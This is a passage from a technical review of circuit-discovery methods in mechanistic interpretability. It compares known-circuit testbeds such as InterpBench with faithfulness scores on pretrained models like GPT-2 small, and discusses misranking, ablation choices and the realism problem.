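This evidence shows that SIIT models resemble small networks trained on one simple task, but not whether they resemble pretrained language models. Another of the researchers' measurements suggests a large difference. They patched single components in GPT-2 small using activations from other indirect object prompts. Patching a component of the published circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. They left out the first MLP block, which changed the answer almost every time but has no clear place in the published circuit. In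 InterpBench's model of the same task, the figures were between 48% and 100% for components in the circuit and at most 0.1% for the others. In 11 of the 16 main models, patching any single component of the circuit changed the answer every time.

The built-in circuits therefore have sharp boundaries and apparently no backups, whereas GPT-2 small spreads the work over components that can partly replace one another. A method that tests components one at a time should find the built-in circuits much more easily. Gupta and colleagues say that their models are very small, do only one task each and have too few features to show how models store many features in overlapping dimensions. They accept that results on InterpBench may not carry over to larger models, but they think a method that fails even on InterpBench is unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

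### How researchers know the known circuit

The circuit in a compiled model is known from its construction. In a trained testbed model, the evidence for the circuit comes from interventions, as it does in GPT-2 small. The interventions are more thorough than in GPT-2 small, because researchers patch parts inside and outside the circuit and know what the output should be each time. But the result still depends on the kind of intervention.

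SIIT patches components with activations from other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues instead replaced single components with their averages, those outside the circuit still had almost no effect. But when they set single components to zero, at least one outside the circuit changed some outputs in 8 of the 16 models. The worst case was a model that computes the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones. Half of its components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed. In the spam model, zeroing any component of the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of the answers.

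Constant contributions can explain much of this. If node B always outputs 7 and node C always outputs −7, setting B to zero changes the network's answer for x = 1 from 5 to −2. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuits with large effects varied little between inputs, but a few did not. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Which circuit counts as correct therefore depends on the kind of ablation, as it did for the Tracr model that Miller and colleagues tested.

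Replacing everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test than replacing one component. When averages were used as the replacements, the 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The two that output a number kept 0% and 53%, where an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. The first computes the share of "x" characters, and 84% of its answers were within 0.25 of the original, which is still a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that replacing so many components pushes the network into states it never normally enters. Backups are another possible cause, since training had patched components outside the circuit only one at a time.

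Newer InterpBench models did better in a test that replaced activations with ones from other prompts, as their training did. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran the known circuits of ten of these models on held-out prompts. The circuits gave the same answers as the full models 97% to 100% of the time.

Geng and colleagues had to add many edges to the answer key. The listed edges come from the original program, but SIIT controls only which heads and MLP blocks affect the output, not which connections they use. They found that running only the listed edges can leave out contributions that the circuit's nodes make in the trained model. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, which increased one circuit from 30 edges to 587. They excluded the indirect object model because they could not work out the same conversion for it.

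Many of the 557 added edges may carry nothing important, so the true number could be anywhere in between. This makes edge-level scores less certain than node-level ones. A method may lose marks for including an edge that the trained model uses but the listed circuit omits, or for missing a listed edge that the model doesn't use. The second problem seems to occur in InterpBench's model for the simplest task, returning the input unchanged, where one component listed in the circuit has no effect on the output when patched.

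## Where known circuits and faithfulness disagree

A method that ranks the edges of a known circuit well does not always get good faithfulness scores on pretrained models, and the reverse also happens. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, exact edge patching does worse than random scores at finding a known circuit, yet has the best CMD of all the baselines on GPT-2 small. Geng and colleagues found that, within a single model, the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits often reproduces fewer of the model's answers. Neither result proves that faithfulness leads researchers to the wrong mechanism, because the first compares scores from different models and the second judges circuits by another behavioural score instead of by the known edges.

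### Two columns of one table

Mueller and colleagues used AUROC to score how well each method ranks the edges of the indirect object circuit built into their benchmark's fifth model. The table lists these scores next to the CMD scores for the same task on two pretrained models. Higher AUROC and lower CMD are better.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
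| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node patching with a single gradient | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
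| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues don't report a correlation between these columns, but one is easy to calculate from their rounded scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between AUROC and CMD on GPT-2 is about 0.1 across the eleven rows, counting a low CMD as good. Most of the disagreement comes from exact patching, and without that row the correlation is about 0.5. Also dropping the random baseline, which does badly on both scores, lowers it to about 0.35.

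The same calculation for Qwen, using all eleven rows, gives about 0.7 for the indirect object task and 0.6 for synthetic multiple choice. So the AUROC column can look almost unrelated to CMD or closely related to it, depending on which pretrained model the CMD scores come from.

Exact patching's AUROC is odd even without the comparison. A score so far below 0.5 means the method tended to rank the true edges near the bottom, and reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP-IG. The low score is also odd because single patches should work well on a model of this kind, since circuits built this way have sharp boundaries and apparently no backups.

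Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the method's weak results: it used fewer examples and tested each edge alone. These could make a ranking poor but don't easily explain an inverted one. A problem with signs might explain the inversion. If most true edges had negative scores and the AUROC calculation used signed values, those edges would rank last however large their effects were.

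The choice of replacement values also affects the two scores in opposite ways. EAP ranks the known circuit's edges slightly better with averages (0.78) than with counterfactual values (0.73), but its CMD on GPT-2 is about ten times worse with averages. This may be partly because the benchmark's own ablation uses counterfactual values, and partly because of strict training. Strict training leaves components outside the known circuit nearly constant, so their average and counterfactual values are almost the same, and EAP gives them a score near zero with either. GPT-2 was not trained this way, so the choice may matter much more there.

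We can't tell from the table whether CMD is a good guide to the true circuit, because the AUROCs come from a small, specially trained model and the CMDs come from GPT-2. A method with a high AUROC and a poor CMD may have found GPT-2's circuit and been scored unfairly by CMD. It may also work on the small model and fail on GPT-2, in which case both scores are right. And because all the AUROCs come from one model, any peculiarity of its circuit affects every row. Seven methods score between 0.71 and 0.81, a narrow range given that the random baseline scored 0.44 instead of 0.5. Gupta and colleagues found plain EAP far behind the best methods on their 16 models, but here it scores slightly higher than EAP-IG with blended inputs.

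Later results have added little to this comparison. The table Arad and colleagues published for the 2025 shared task has no AUROC for any of the new entries, so only their faithfulness on pretrained models counted.

### Comparing circuits within one model

Geng and colleagues avoid the first problem by comparing two circuits for the same task in the same model. The circuits are also the same size, so neither benefits from keeping more of the model. The study covers ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks for which human analysts had published circuits. Three of the four use GPT-2 small: identifying indirect objects, completing a range of years, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The fourth is the Python documentation task in a four-layer model. The *reference circuit* for each task is either the built-in one or the published one.

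Every circuit S gets two scores:

F(S) = − average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit and the model agree

F is the faithfulness score, and its best possible value is 0. Geng and colleagues calculate it on 100 prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit in three ways: with activations from another prompt (*resampling*), with averages, and with zeros. They calculate Q on 100 different prompts and always use resampling, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. On the year task, Q is instead the share of correct answers.

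The circuit with the higher Q counts as the better one, B, and the other as the worse one, W. A *misranking* is a pair for which the two scores conflict:

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

The circuits come from two sources. For the first experiment, the researchers edited the reference circuits by removing some edges at random and adding the same number from elsewhere in the model. For the acronym task, they swapped whole heads instead. They swapped between one edge and 75% of the circuit, making up to 30 versions at each level. The reference circuit for indirect object identification agrees with GPT-2 on 99% of answers. Swapping 20% of its edges lowers the average agreement to 66%, and swapping 75% lowers it to 48%, about what guessing between the two names would give.

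Edited circuits show whether the scores conflict even without a search method. In the second experiment, the researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method (edge-level subnetwork probing) 30 times each on every task, with different samples of prompts. They cut each resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit and compared circuits from the same method with one another.

### How often the scores conflict

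The table gives the share of misranked pairs, excluding pairs that include a reference circuit. The rates for edited circuits combine the counts Geng and colleagues list for each task.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, four published tasks | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Edited, InterpBench | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Discovered, four published tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
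| Discovered, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

With resampling, faithfulness misranks discovered circuits more often than edited ones. This is unsurprising, because the edited circuits range from nearly intact to useless, while most circuits found by one method are about equally good and so harder to rank.

Misranking was also about twice as common on the published tasks as on InterpBench (18.0% against 8.7%), partly because InterpBench has more ties. A pair with equal Q can't be misranked but still counts in the total. About 15% of the discovered pairs on the published tasks are tied, compared with 38% on InterpBench. Without those pairs, the rates are 21% and 14%. The effect is clearest for EAP-IG, whose circuits agreed with the model on every answer in seven of the ten InterpBench tasks. That left almost no pairs that could be misranked, and its rate was 2.5%, compared with 24.4%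 on the published tasks.

When ties are excluded, the rate at which faithfulness with zero ablation and Q scores rank two discovered circuits differently rises to 49% on the published tasks and 47% on InterpBench, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The gap between the two groups of tasks also depends on the faithfulness metric. With the logit difference instead of KL divergence, resampling misranks 16.4% of pairs on the published tasks and 21.7% on InterpBench. Geng and colleagues rightly don't attribute the gap under KL divergence to the size of the models or how they were made, since the tasks and the available circuits differ too. The results show that misranking occurs in both groups, but not that it is generally worse in models with ordinary training.

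The logit-difference results are more relevant to the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Two circuits from the same model and task share the denominator and baseline of the faithfulness ratio, so the circuit with the larger logit difference also has the higher faithfulness. CPR rewards higher faithfulness at any one circuit size. Geng and colleagues didn't test a score like CMD, which rewards closeness to the full model's logit difference, and they didn't combine scores from several circuit sizes.

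### How much a misranking costs

Most misranked pairs of discovered circuits are nearly equal in quality. On three of the four published tasks, Q is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each), so one answer changes Q by a third of a percentage point. Across all four tasks, the median loss under resampling is 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. On InterpBench, where each prompt has nine positions to score, the median loss is 0.11 points, or three answers in 2,700.

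| Discovered circuits | Misranked pairs | Median loss in Q | Pairs losing 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tasks, resampling | 959 | 0.67 | 36 |
| Published tasks, averages | 1,467 | 1.00 | 136 |
| Published tasks, zeros | 2,192 | 1.67 | 506 |
| InterpBench, resampling | 1,310 | 0.11 | 2 |
| InterpBench, averages | 1,813 | 0.33 | 24 |
| InterpBench, zeros | 4,362 | 0.37 | 299 |

A difference of two answers in 300 could easily reverse on another set of prompts. If two circuits are equally good, chance determines which has the higher Q, so faithfulness will "misrank" them about half the time. Some of the 18% is probably noise of this kind. Under resampling, only 0.7% of discovered pairs on the published tasks are misranked with a loss of at least 5 points.

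Losses are often larger among edited circuits. Under resampling, the loss was at least 5 points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the published tasks and in 1,138 of the 4,787 on InterpBench. Under zero ablation, it was at least 5 points in about two thirds of misranked pairs. On the year task, zero ablation misranked 26 of the 30 comparisons between the published circuit and a version with half its edges swapped, although the published circuit gets 99.7% of the answers right and the swapped versions average 56%.

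Ranking a circuit doesn't always get steadily easier or harder as the damage increases. With averages, Geng and colleagues found 2 misrankings in 30 comparisons after swapping one edge of the indirect object reference, 25 after swapping 5% of the edges, and none after swapping half. An evaluation could therefore distinguish the published circuit from a badly damaged one and still fail on the closer comparisons that researchers have to make.

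### Built-in circuits against damaged copies

Comparing InterpBench's built-in circuits with edited versions of them comes closest to directly testing faithfulness against a known answer. Each edit replaces a known number of correct edges with incorrect ones, so the edited circuit is necessarily less accurate than the original.

Faithfulness and Q conflicted least often with resampling, in 50 of 1,769 comparisons (2.8%), and none of those conflicts involved a loss of 5 points or more. With averages the rate was 4.7%, and one conflict involved a loss that large. With zeros the rate was 30%, and 364 conflicts did. All ten built-in circuits agree with their models on more than 97% of answers, so an edited version can't be 5 points better, and the damaged circuit must have had the higher faithfulness in each of those 364 cases.

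This is a failure to recognize a known circuit, but the problem may be the circuit used as the correct answer more than faithfulness itself. Replacing activations with zeros also removes any constants that components outside the circuit contribute, so the circuit that is correct under resampling may no longer be correct.

Resampling's good result is limited too, because random swaps usually break a circuit in obvious ways, while a localization method makes mistakes that look plausible. When Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuits with discovered ones, the conflict rate was a little higher, at 4.6%, though again no conflict reached 5 points.

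### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call *context distortion*. During a test, components inside the circuit receive a mixture of current and replaced signals that never occurs in the intact model. This mixture can disrupt one circuit more than another, and the less disrupted circuit gets the higher faithfulness score, even if the other is closer to what the model normally does.

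They tested this on 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half from the published tasks and half from InterpBench. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points, with an average of 3.36, and KL divergence favoured the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they did the following:

1. Run the intact model on each prompt and store the signals along its edges.
2. Choose some of the model's nodes at random.
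3. Test both circuits again, but wherever a circuit excludes an edge into one of those nodes, send the stored signal from the intact model instead of the replacement value.
4. Check whether the circuit with the higher original Q now has the higher faithfulness.

They tried ten random selections of 80% of the eligible nodes, then ten each of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A pair counted as repaired if any single selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts.

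Restoring nodes repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the nodes was enough, typically a single node with 17 excluded edges. The effect of a restoration also carried over well to new prompts. Counting only the first success at each level would still have given 95 repairs.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence that those signals had made the ranking wrong. Suppose circuit B lacks an edge that carries the repeated name to a name mover, and circuit W includes it. Restoring the intact signal gives B the missing information. B may then score higher because the test made up for the missing edge, not because it removed an unfair disadvantage. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit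 would not compute itself, and they present restoration as a diagnostic, not a new way to score circuits.

The search also allowed up to 50 attempts to reverse each ranking, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. The most useful control would apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search reversed nearly all of those too, the 96 repairs would show only that rankings of similar circuits are easy to overturn.

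Context distortion also doesn't easily explain the conflicts under resampling, because Q comes from resampled runs too, so any distortion from the replacement values affects both scores. The scores differ in the prompts they use and in whether they measure the whole output distribution or just the chosen answer. With averages or zeros, the replacement values differ as well, which helps explain the higher conflict rates. The results don't show that resampling is the best ablation, because a Q based on averages would probably have favoured averages.

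### Is the circuit with more matching answers better?

The claim that faithfulness picks the worse circuit depends on using Q to define "worse". An invented example shows how that definition can go wrong. The table gives the probability of "Mary" on two prompts where "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average KL divergence | Answers that match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
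| Full model | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Circuit D | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Circuit E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 100% |

Circuit D is closer to the model on both prompts, but on the first it falls just below one half and gives the other name. Circuit E gives the same answer as the model on both. Circuit E is better by Q, so this pair counts as a misranking. Most people who want to know how the model works would probably choose circuit D.

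Geng and colleagues recognize that the two measures can differ in this way, but they cite the pairs with large losses as evidence that this doesn't fully explain the conflicts. They also compared discovered circuits on the published tasks across the three kinds of ablation. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the circuit with the lower Q, so these conflicts can't be a quirk of KL divergence. Only 144 of them involved a loss of 5 points or more.

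Q is also a poor measure of whether a method has found the known edges. EAP-IG's circuits have a higher average Q than the built-in circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, and an equal one on the tenth. On one task, the built-in circuit agrees with the model on 97.8% of answers, while EAP-IG's circuits agree on 100%.

Part of the explanation is that the converted answer key includes many edges that may do nothing, while EAP-IG could use the same number of edges anywhere in the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing edge can hide gaps in a circuit, so even the built-in circuits' high Q scores are weak evidence about individual edges.

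Geng and colleagues did not count matching edges because they wanted to allow for different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. Hanna and colleagues had already argued that overlap with a reference is no substitute for faithfulness. But Q has the same weakness as faithfulness, because both measure only the output of a model with most of its edges replaced. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism, and that their results concern behaviour and do not identify the mechanism.

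On the Python documentation task, a higher Q can mean little, because both of the circuits being compared usually give a different answer from the model. The published circuit gives the same answer as the model only 34% of the time, and the average for discovered circuits is between 28% and 37%, depending on the method. Leaving this task out lowers the misranking rate for discovered circuits on the published tasks only from 18.0% to 16.8%, so it isn't responsible for the overall result.

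Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, tested the same published circuit by ablating whole heads instead of edges. When they replaced the heads' activations with those from another prompt, the circuit matched 47% of the model's correct answers and 39% of its wrong ones. Its faithfulness by logit difference was 0.77, which would look respectable on its own. When they used average activations instead, faithfulness was 1.02, but the circuit still reproduced only 36% of the model's wrong answers.

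Q can also miss this kind of gap, because GPT-2 small makes only about one error in a set of 100 prompts for the indirect object task.

The results are a good reason not to prefer one of two similar circuits just because its faithfulness is slightly higher. They are less useful for choosing between methods. On the indirect object task, average agreement with the model ranges from 86% for the learned-mask method to 98% for EAP-IG, a far bigger gap than the fraction of a point that separates most misranked pairs. A score that often puts similar circuits in the wrong order could still rank those methods correctly, but Geng and colleagues didn't test whether faithfulness does.

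## Whether combining the two tests solves the realism problem

Researchers can measure a circuit's faithfulness in a pretrained model, but they can't check whether the most faithful circuit is the right one. Checking that requires a model built to have a known answer, and such models are unlike pretrained ones, so the results may not carry over. This is the *realism problem*. Researchers have tried or proposed six ways around it, by combining the two tests, adding further checks or building better testbeds. None yet shows which methods find the right circuits in a pretrained model, although several catch errors that a single score would miss.

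### Reporting both scores

The simplest way to combine the tests is to report the two scores side by side, as Mueller and colleagues do. When the scores disagree, readers can't tell which one to believe, because the AUROC comes from one small model and the faithfulness scores come from others. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead measured both on the same 16 known-circuit models, testing five existing methods and two new ones. The table gives averages over the 16 models. Average precision, like AUROC, is computed by comparing a ranking with the known edges, but it falls further when wrong edges are ranked at the top.

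| Method | Average precision | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 | 0.945 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.956 |
| PGExplainer (new) | 0.553 | 0.105 | 0.894 |
| Edge-level SP (learned mask) | 0.509 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| Graph Circuit Learning (new) | 0.489 | 0.179 | 0.820 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.831 |
| Node-level SP (learned mask) | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.861 |

On the same models, the two kinds of score agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between average precision and CMD across the seven rows. ACDC and EAP-IG do well on both. The clearest disagreement is between EAP and edge-level SP. EAP has the higher mean AUROC, which counts all cut-offs (0.90 against 0.85), but its CMD is more than three times as large. To the extent that we trust the answer key, this means edge-level SP keeps the model's output steadier despite ranking the known edges worse. If the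 two methods disagreed in this way on GPT-2 small, we would have only the CMD scores and would prefer edge-level SP.

CPR and CMD add up to 0.999 in every row, the full width of the curve, so faithfulness never rose noticeably above 1. Either circuits in these models don't overshoot, or the output measure that Tan and colleagues used doesn't allow it. In pretrained models, overshoot accounts for most of the highest CPR scores, so this comparison can't show whether CPR is a good guide when overshoot is common.

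The known-circuit score also depends on which circuit sizes are used to calculate it. Following Mueller and colleagues, Tan and colleagues first calculated AUROC from circuits of ten sizes. The models are so small that the median circuit from nearly every method contained no true edges at the three smallest sizes. When they included all cut-offs, PGExplainer's median AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.887, and ACDC moved into first place with 0.979. Some disagreements between AUROC and faithfulness may therefore come from how researchers draw the AUROC curve.

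### Known circuits as a filter

A second option is to use known circuits to rule methods out. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. They also warn that InterpBench results may not represent larger models. The two statements are compatible if failing on InterpBench rules a method out but passing doesn't show that it will work on a real model.

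Exact edge patching is evidence against this rule, though not conclusive evidence. Its AUROC of 0.28 on the benchmark's known-circuit model would have failed any sensible filter, yet it had the best CMD of all the baselines on GPT-2 small. However, GPT-2 small is far from state of the art, the same method did poorly on Qwen, and the low AUROC may also reflect a problem with signs. Exact patching of whole attention heads later tied for the best average faithfulness across three models, including Llama, so rejecting exact patching because of one bad AUROC would have excluded a useful method.

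Plain EAP was far behind the other methods in the original InterpBench comparison, but on the pretrained models in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, its average CMD was almost as good as that of EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on InterpBench because the models there had very small gradients, possibly a side effect of strict training.

A worst-case test has to be easier than the real problem in every way that matters to the method. InterpBench models are easier because each does one task and has a sharply bounded circuit with no apparent backups, but they are harder for methods that depend on gradients. A failure on InterpBench therefore carries over to pretrained models only if its cause is also present in them, and the score alone doesn't identify the cause.

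Whether EAP passes also depends on which known-circuit models a researcher picks. On the 16 models that Tan and colleagues held out, 15 of them from InterpBench, EAP's median AUROC over all cut-offs was 0.960, close to 0.975 for EAP-IG. Its mean was only 0.896 because a few bad results pulled it down. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten InterpBench tasks. EAP's circuits gave the same answers as the full model at least 95% of the time on eight tasks, but only 59% and 26% of the time on the other two. A researcher who tested EAP only on those two tasks would reject it, despite its good results on the other eight. Such failures are more useful for debugging than for filtering out methods. EAP-IG's circuits matched the model completely on both of the tasks where EAP failed, so a researcher could look for what the extra gradients detect there and then check whether GPT-2 has the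 same feature.

### Checking the measure on known circuits

Researchers could also use known circuits to estimate how often the faithfulness measure is wrong, then apply the measure to real models. This implicitly assumes that the measure is wrong about as often on pretrained models as on the testbed.

The available evidence is against the premise. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by the same method, the circuit with worse answer agreement got the better faithfulness score about twice as often on the published tasks as on InterpBench. The rates for each method differ even more. The table shows the share of misranked pairs when the replacement values come from other prompts.

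| Method that found the circuits | InterpBench | Published tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge-level SP | 16.2% | 13.2% |

On InterpBench, faithfulness looks most trustworthy for circuits from EAP-IG and least trustworthy for those from edge-level SP. The two methods swap ranks on the published tasks, so the InterpBench results would be a misleading guide to when to trust faithfulness on those tasks.

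This doesn't show that faithfulness works worse in pretrained models, since the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways and the overall gap reverses when logit difference replaces KL divergence. For circuits that the researchers made by editing a reference, the rates for single tasks overlap, ranging from 4.4% to 7.8% on the published tasks and from 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

A misranking rate also depends on which circuits the researcher compares. Suppose a measure misranks 20% of pairs that are nearly equal in quality and 1% of all other pairs. If a tenth of the pairs in a testbed are nearly equal, the overall rate is

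0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

If four fifths of the pairs from a real model are nearly equal, the rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%

The premise is that the measure is equally good in both cases. Researchers could make this more plausible by reporting rates separately for pairs with small and large differences in quality. But to choose the right rate for a pretrained model, they would need to know the difference in quality, which nobody can measure without the true circuit. Geng and colleagues use answer agreement as a substitute, which is itself a behavioural score.

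Known circuits can still reveal that a measure is bad. Zero ablation often scores damaged copies of InterpBench's circuits higher than the originals, which is a good reason to distrust it on those models, even if flaws in the answer key partly explain the result.

### Training a localizer on known circuits

Tan and colleagues use known circuits as training data. Their main method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a *graph neural network* (a network that takes a graph as its input) to recognize circuit edges, then applies the trained network to models outside its training data.

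The network receives six vectors for each edge. Three describe the edge's two ends: the sending component's activation on the original prompt, its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient at the receiving component. The other three are what the edge transmits on each prompt and the gradient traced back along the edge. The network then passes information between edges where one leads into the next, because the effect of patching one edge can depend on another. EAP leaves out these interactions and adds up separate estimates. The network outputs a score for how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit, and it is trained to match the known answers. On a new model, the method needs about as many runs of that model as EAP does, plus one pass through the trained network.

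The difficulty was finding enough different circuits to learn from. InterpBench has 86 models, but Tan and colleagues dropped 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others once the scoring merged each head's inputs. To add variety, they took 30 programs from another collection and tried to use strict training to produce a model for each. In 21 cases the trained model failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile, which left eight. The final training pool had 25 models, which fell into only seven groups of related programs or circuits. None of the 16 test models was closely related to any in the pool.

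The learned network transferred to the test models, with a median AUROC of 0.946. This fell to 0.926 when the researchers stopped edges from exchanging information. The largest test model had 1,520 edges, compared with 262 in the largest training model, so the network also worked on much larger graphs than it was trained on.

It still didn't beat the best methods that search each model from scratch. With all cut-offs included, its median AUROC was 0.945, below those of ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP. The gap was wider for small circuits, when Tan and colleagues limited each method to at most as many edges as the true circuit contains (a median of 5.7% of the model's edges).

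| Method | Share of kept edges that are true | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| EAP | 60% | 59% |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 53% | 46% |

These are medians, and even the best methods missed about two fifths of the true edges. An AUROC near 0.95 can therefore make the circuit a researcher would examine look more accurate than it is.

The learned network also had the worst CMD of the seven methods. Its training rewarded matching the labelled edges but not preserving the model's output. Tan and colleagues suggest adding a faithfulness objective, which might improve both scores.

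Seven groups is also a small number for choosing among 46 versions of the method. One version averaged 0.931 on held-out parts of the training pool but only 0.80 on the 16 test models. The eight added models include only programs that strict training could instil, so the pool may lack the kinds of algorithm that are hard to train this way.

All these results concern transfer from one set of known-circuit models to another. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models and leave pretrained ones for future work. Their models have no normalization layers, so a fixed linear map describes exactly what each edge transmits. A fixed map would not be exact in ordinary transformers, which rescale the signal entering each component by an amount that depends on the input. The larger obstacle is that anyone who applied the network to GPT-2 small would have to judge its circuits by faithfulness,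 and so would again depend on a measure that nobody has validated there.

Their other new method, PGExplainer, which they adapted from work on graph networks, relies less on known circuits. It learns a separate mask for each model from that model's prompts and outputs alone, and they used known circuits only to choose its settings. Researchers could choose the settings of any existing method the same way. This would require less of the testbed, since only the settings would have to carry over to real models.

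### Six checks instead of one score

A further approach is to stay on pretrained models and ask more of each circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs thirteen localization methods and applies six checks to the results:

- *Patching*: faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes counterfactual values.
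- *Ablation*: faithfulness when everything outside it takes zeros or averages.
- *Stability*: how much the circuit changes when the search uses a different sample of prompts.
- *Robustness*: whether the patching score survives rewording, added distractions or a different kind of counterfactual.
- *Baselines*: whether the circuit beats random circuits of the same size, and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
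- *Generalization*: whether the circuit also works on a related task.

The table covers six methods run on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For each method, it gives the results of the first two checks and the share of 15 heads from the published circuit that appeared among the method's 15 top-ranked components.

| Method | Patching | Ablation (zeros) | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
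| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that blends the two inputs along a path fitted to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T splits every activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and the remainder, and follows both forward through the model. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to their own set-up, which forces ACDC's list of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

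Using both tests separates methods that would look equal on a single score. EAP and EAP-GP both have perfect patching scores, but EAP-GP does far worse under ablation, when zeros replace the rest of the model. In a test of EAP-IG on this task in six models from different families, patching scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 and ablation scores from 0.24 to 1.00.

CD-T does well on both kinds of faithfulness, yet its top 15 components include none of the published heads, because 12 of the 15 are MLP blocks. CD-T may have found a different mechanism, or the mismatch may reflect the published account, which left the MLP blocks unexplained. CD-T's circuit may also have been large, since the circuits in two other models kept 70% of all components at the same setting. A circuit that large would probably include many of the published heads, ranked below the top 15.

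The comparison that singled out CD-T isn't one of the six checks. It requires a reference circuit, which exists for only a few tasks, and the reference for this task is incomplete. The six checks also don't test whether the circuit is necessary, because none of them removes it while leaving the rest of the model intact.

Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. Across the six models, circuits found on different samples of prompts shared 80% to 92% of the components found in either one. But two random circuits that each keep 70% of the components would share about 54% by the same measure. A method that returned the same wrong circuit every time would also score well on stability.

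There is no set rule for combining the six scores, and the right one may depend on what the circuit is for. Seth and colleagues used ten scoring methods to decide which 30% of a Llama model to delete, then tested how well it still answered yes-or-no questions. The methods with better patching scores tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.78). This result comes from a single run of one model on one task, so the exact figure may not replicate. When they instead stored parts of two models at lower numerical precision, the ablation score predicted how much accuracy the models kept (a correlation of 0.73), but the patching score did not.

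All of their studies used pretrained models. Running the same six checks on models whose circuits are known would show which checks detect a missing or spurious edge. It would also be an easy way to test whether six checks catch more errors than one.

### More realistic testbeds

The remaining option is to make the known-circuit models more like real ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each model to carry out many circuits instead of one. Researchers would then know which components belong to which task, and could see whether a method confuses one task's components with another's. They could also build in two routes to the same answer and check whether a method returns one, both or a mixture. Real models seem to have such alternatives. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* cites work on factual recall that found several independent mechanisms whose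 contributions add up. It also cites Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who studied how models keep track of which items belong together and found three interacting mechanisms where earlier work had identified a single circuit. The designer would still choose the number of routes and the boundaries between them, and these may be much tidier than anything ordinary training produces.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

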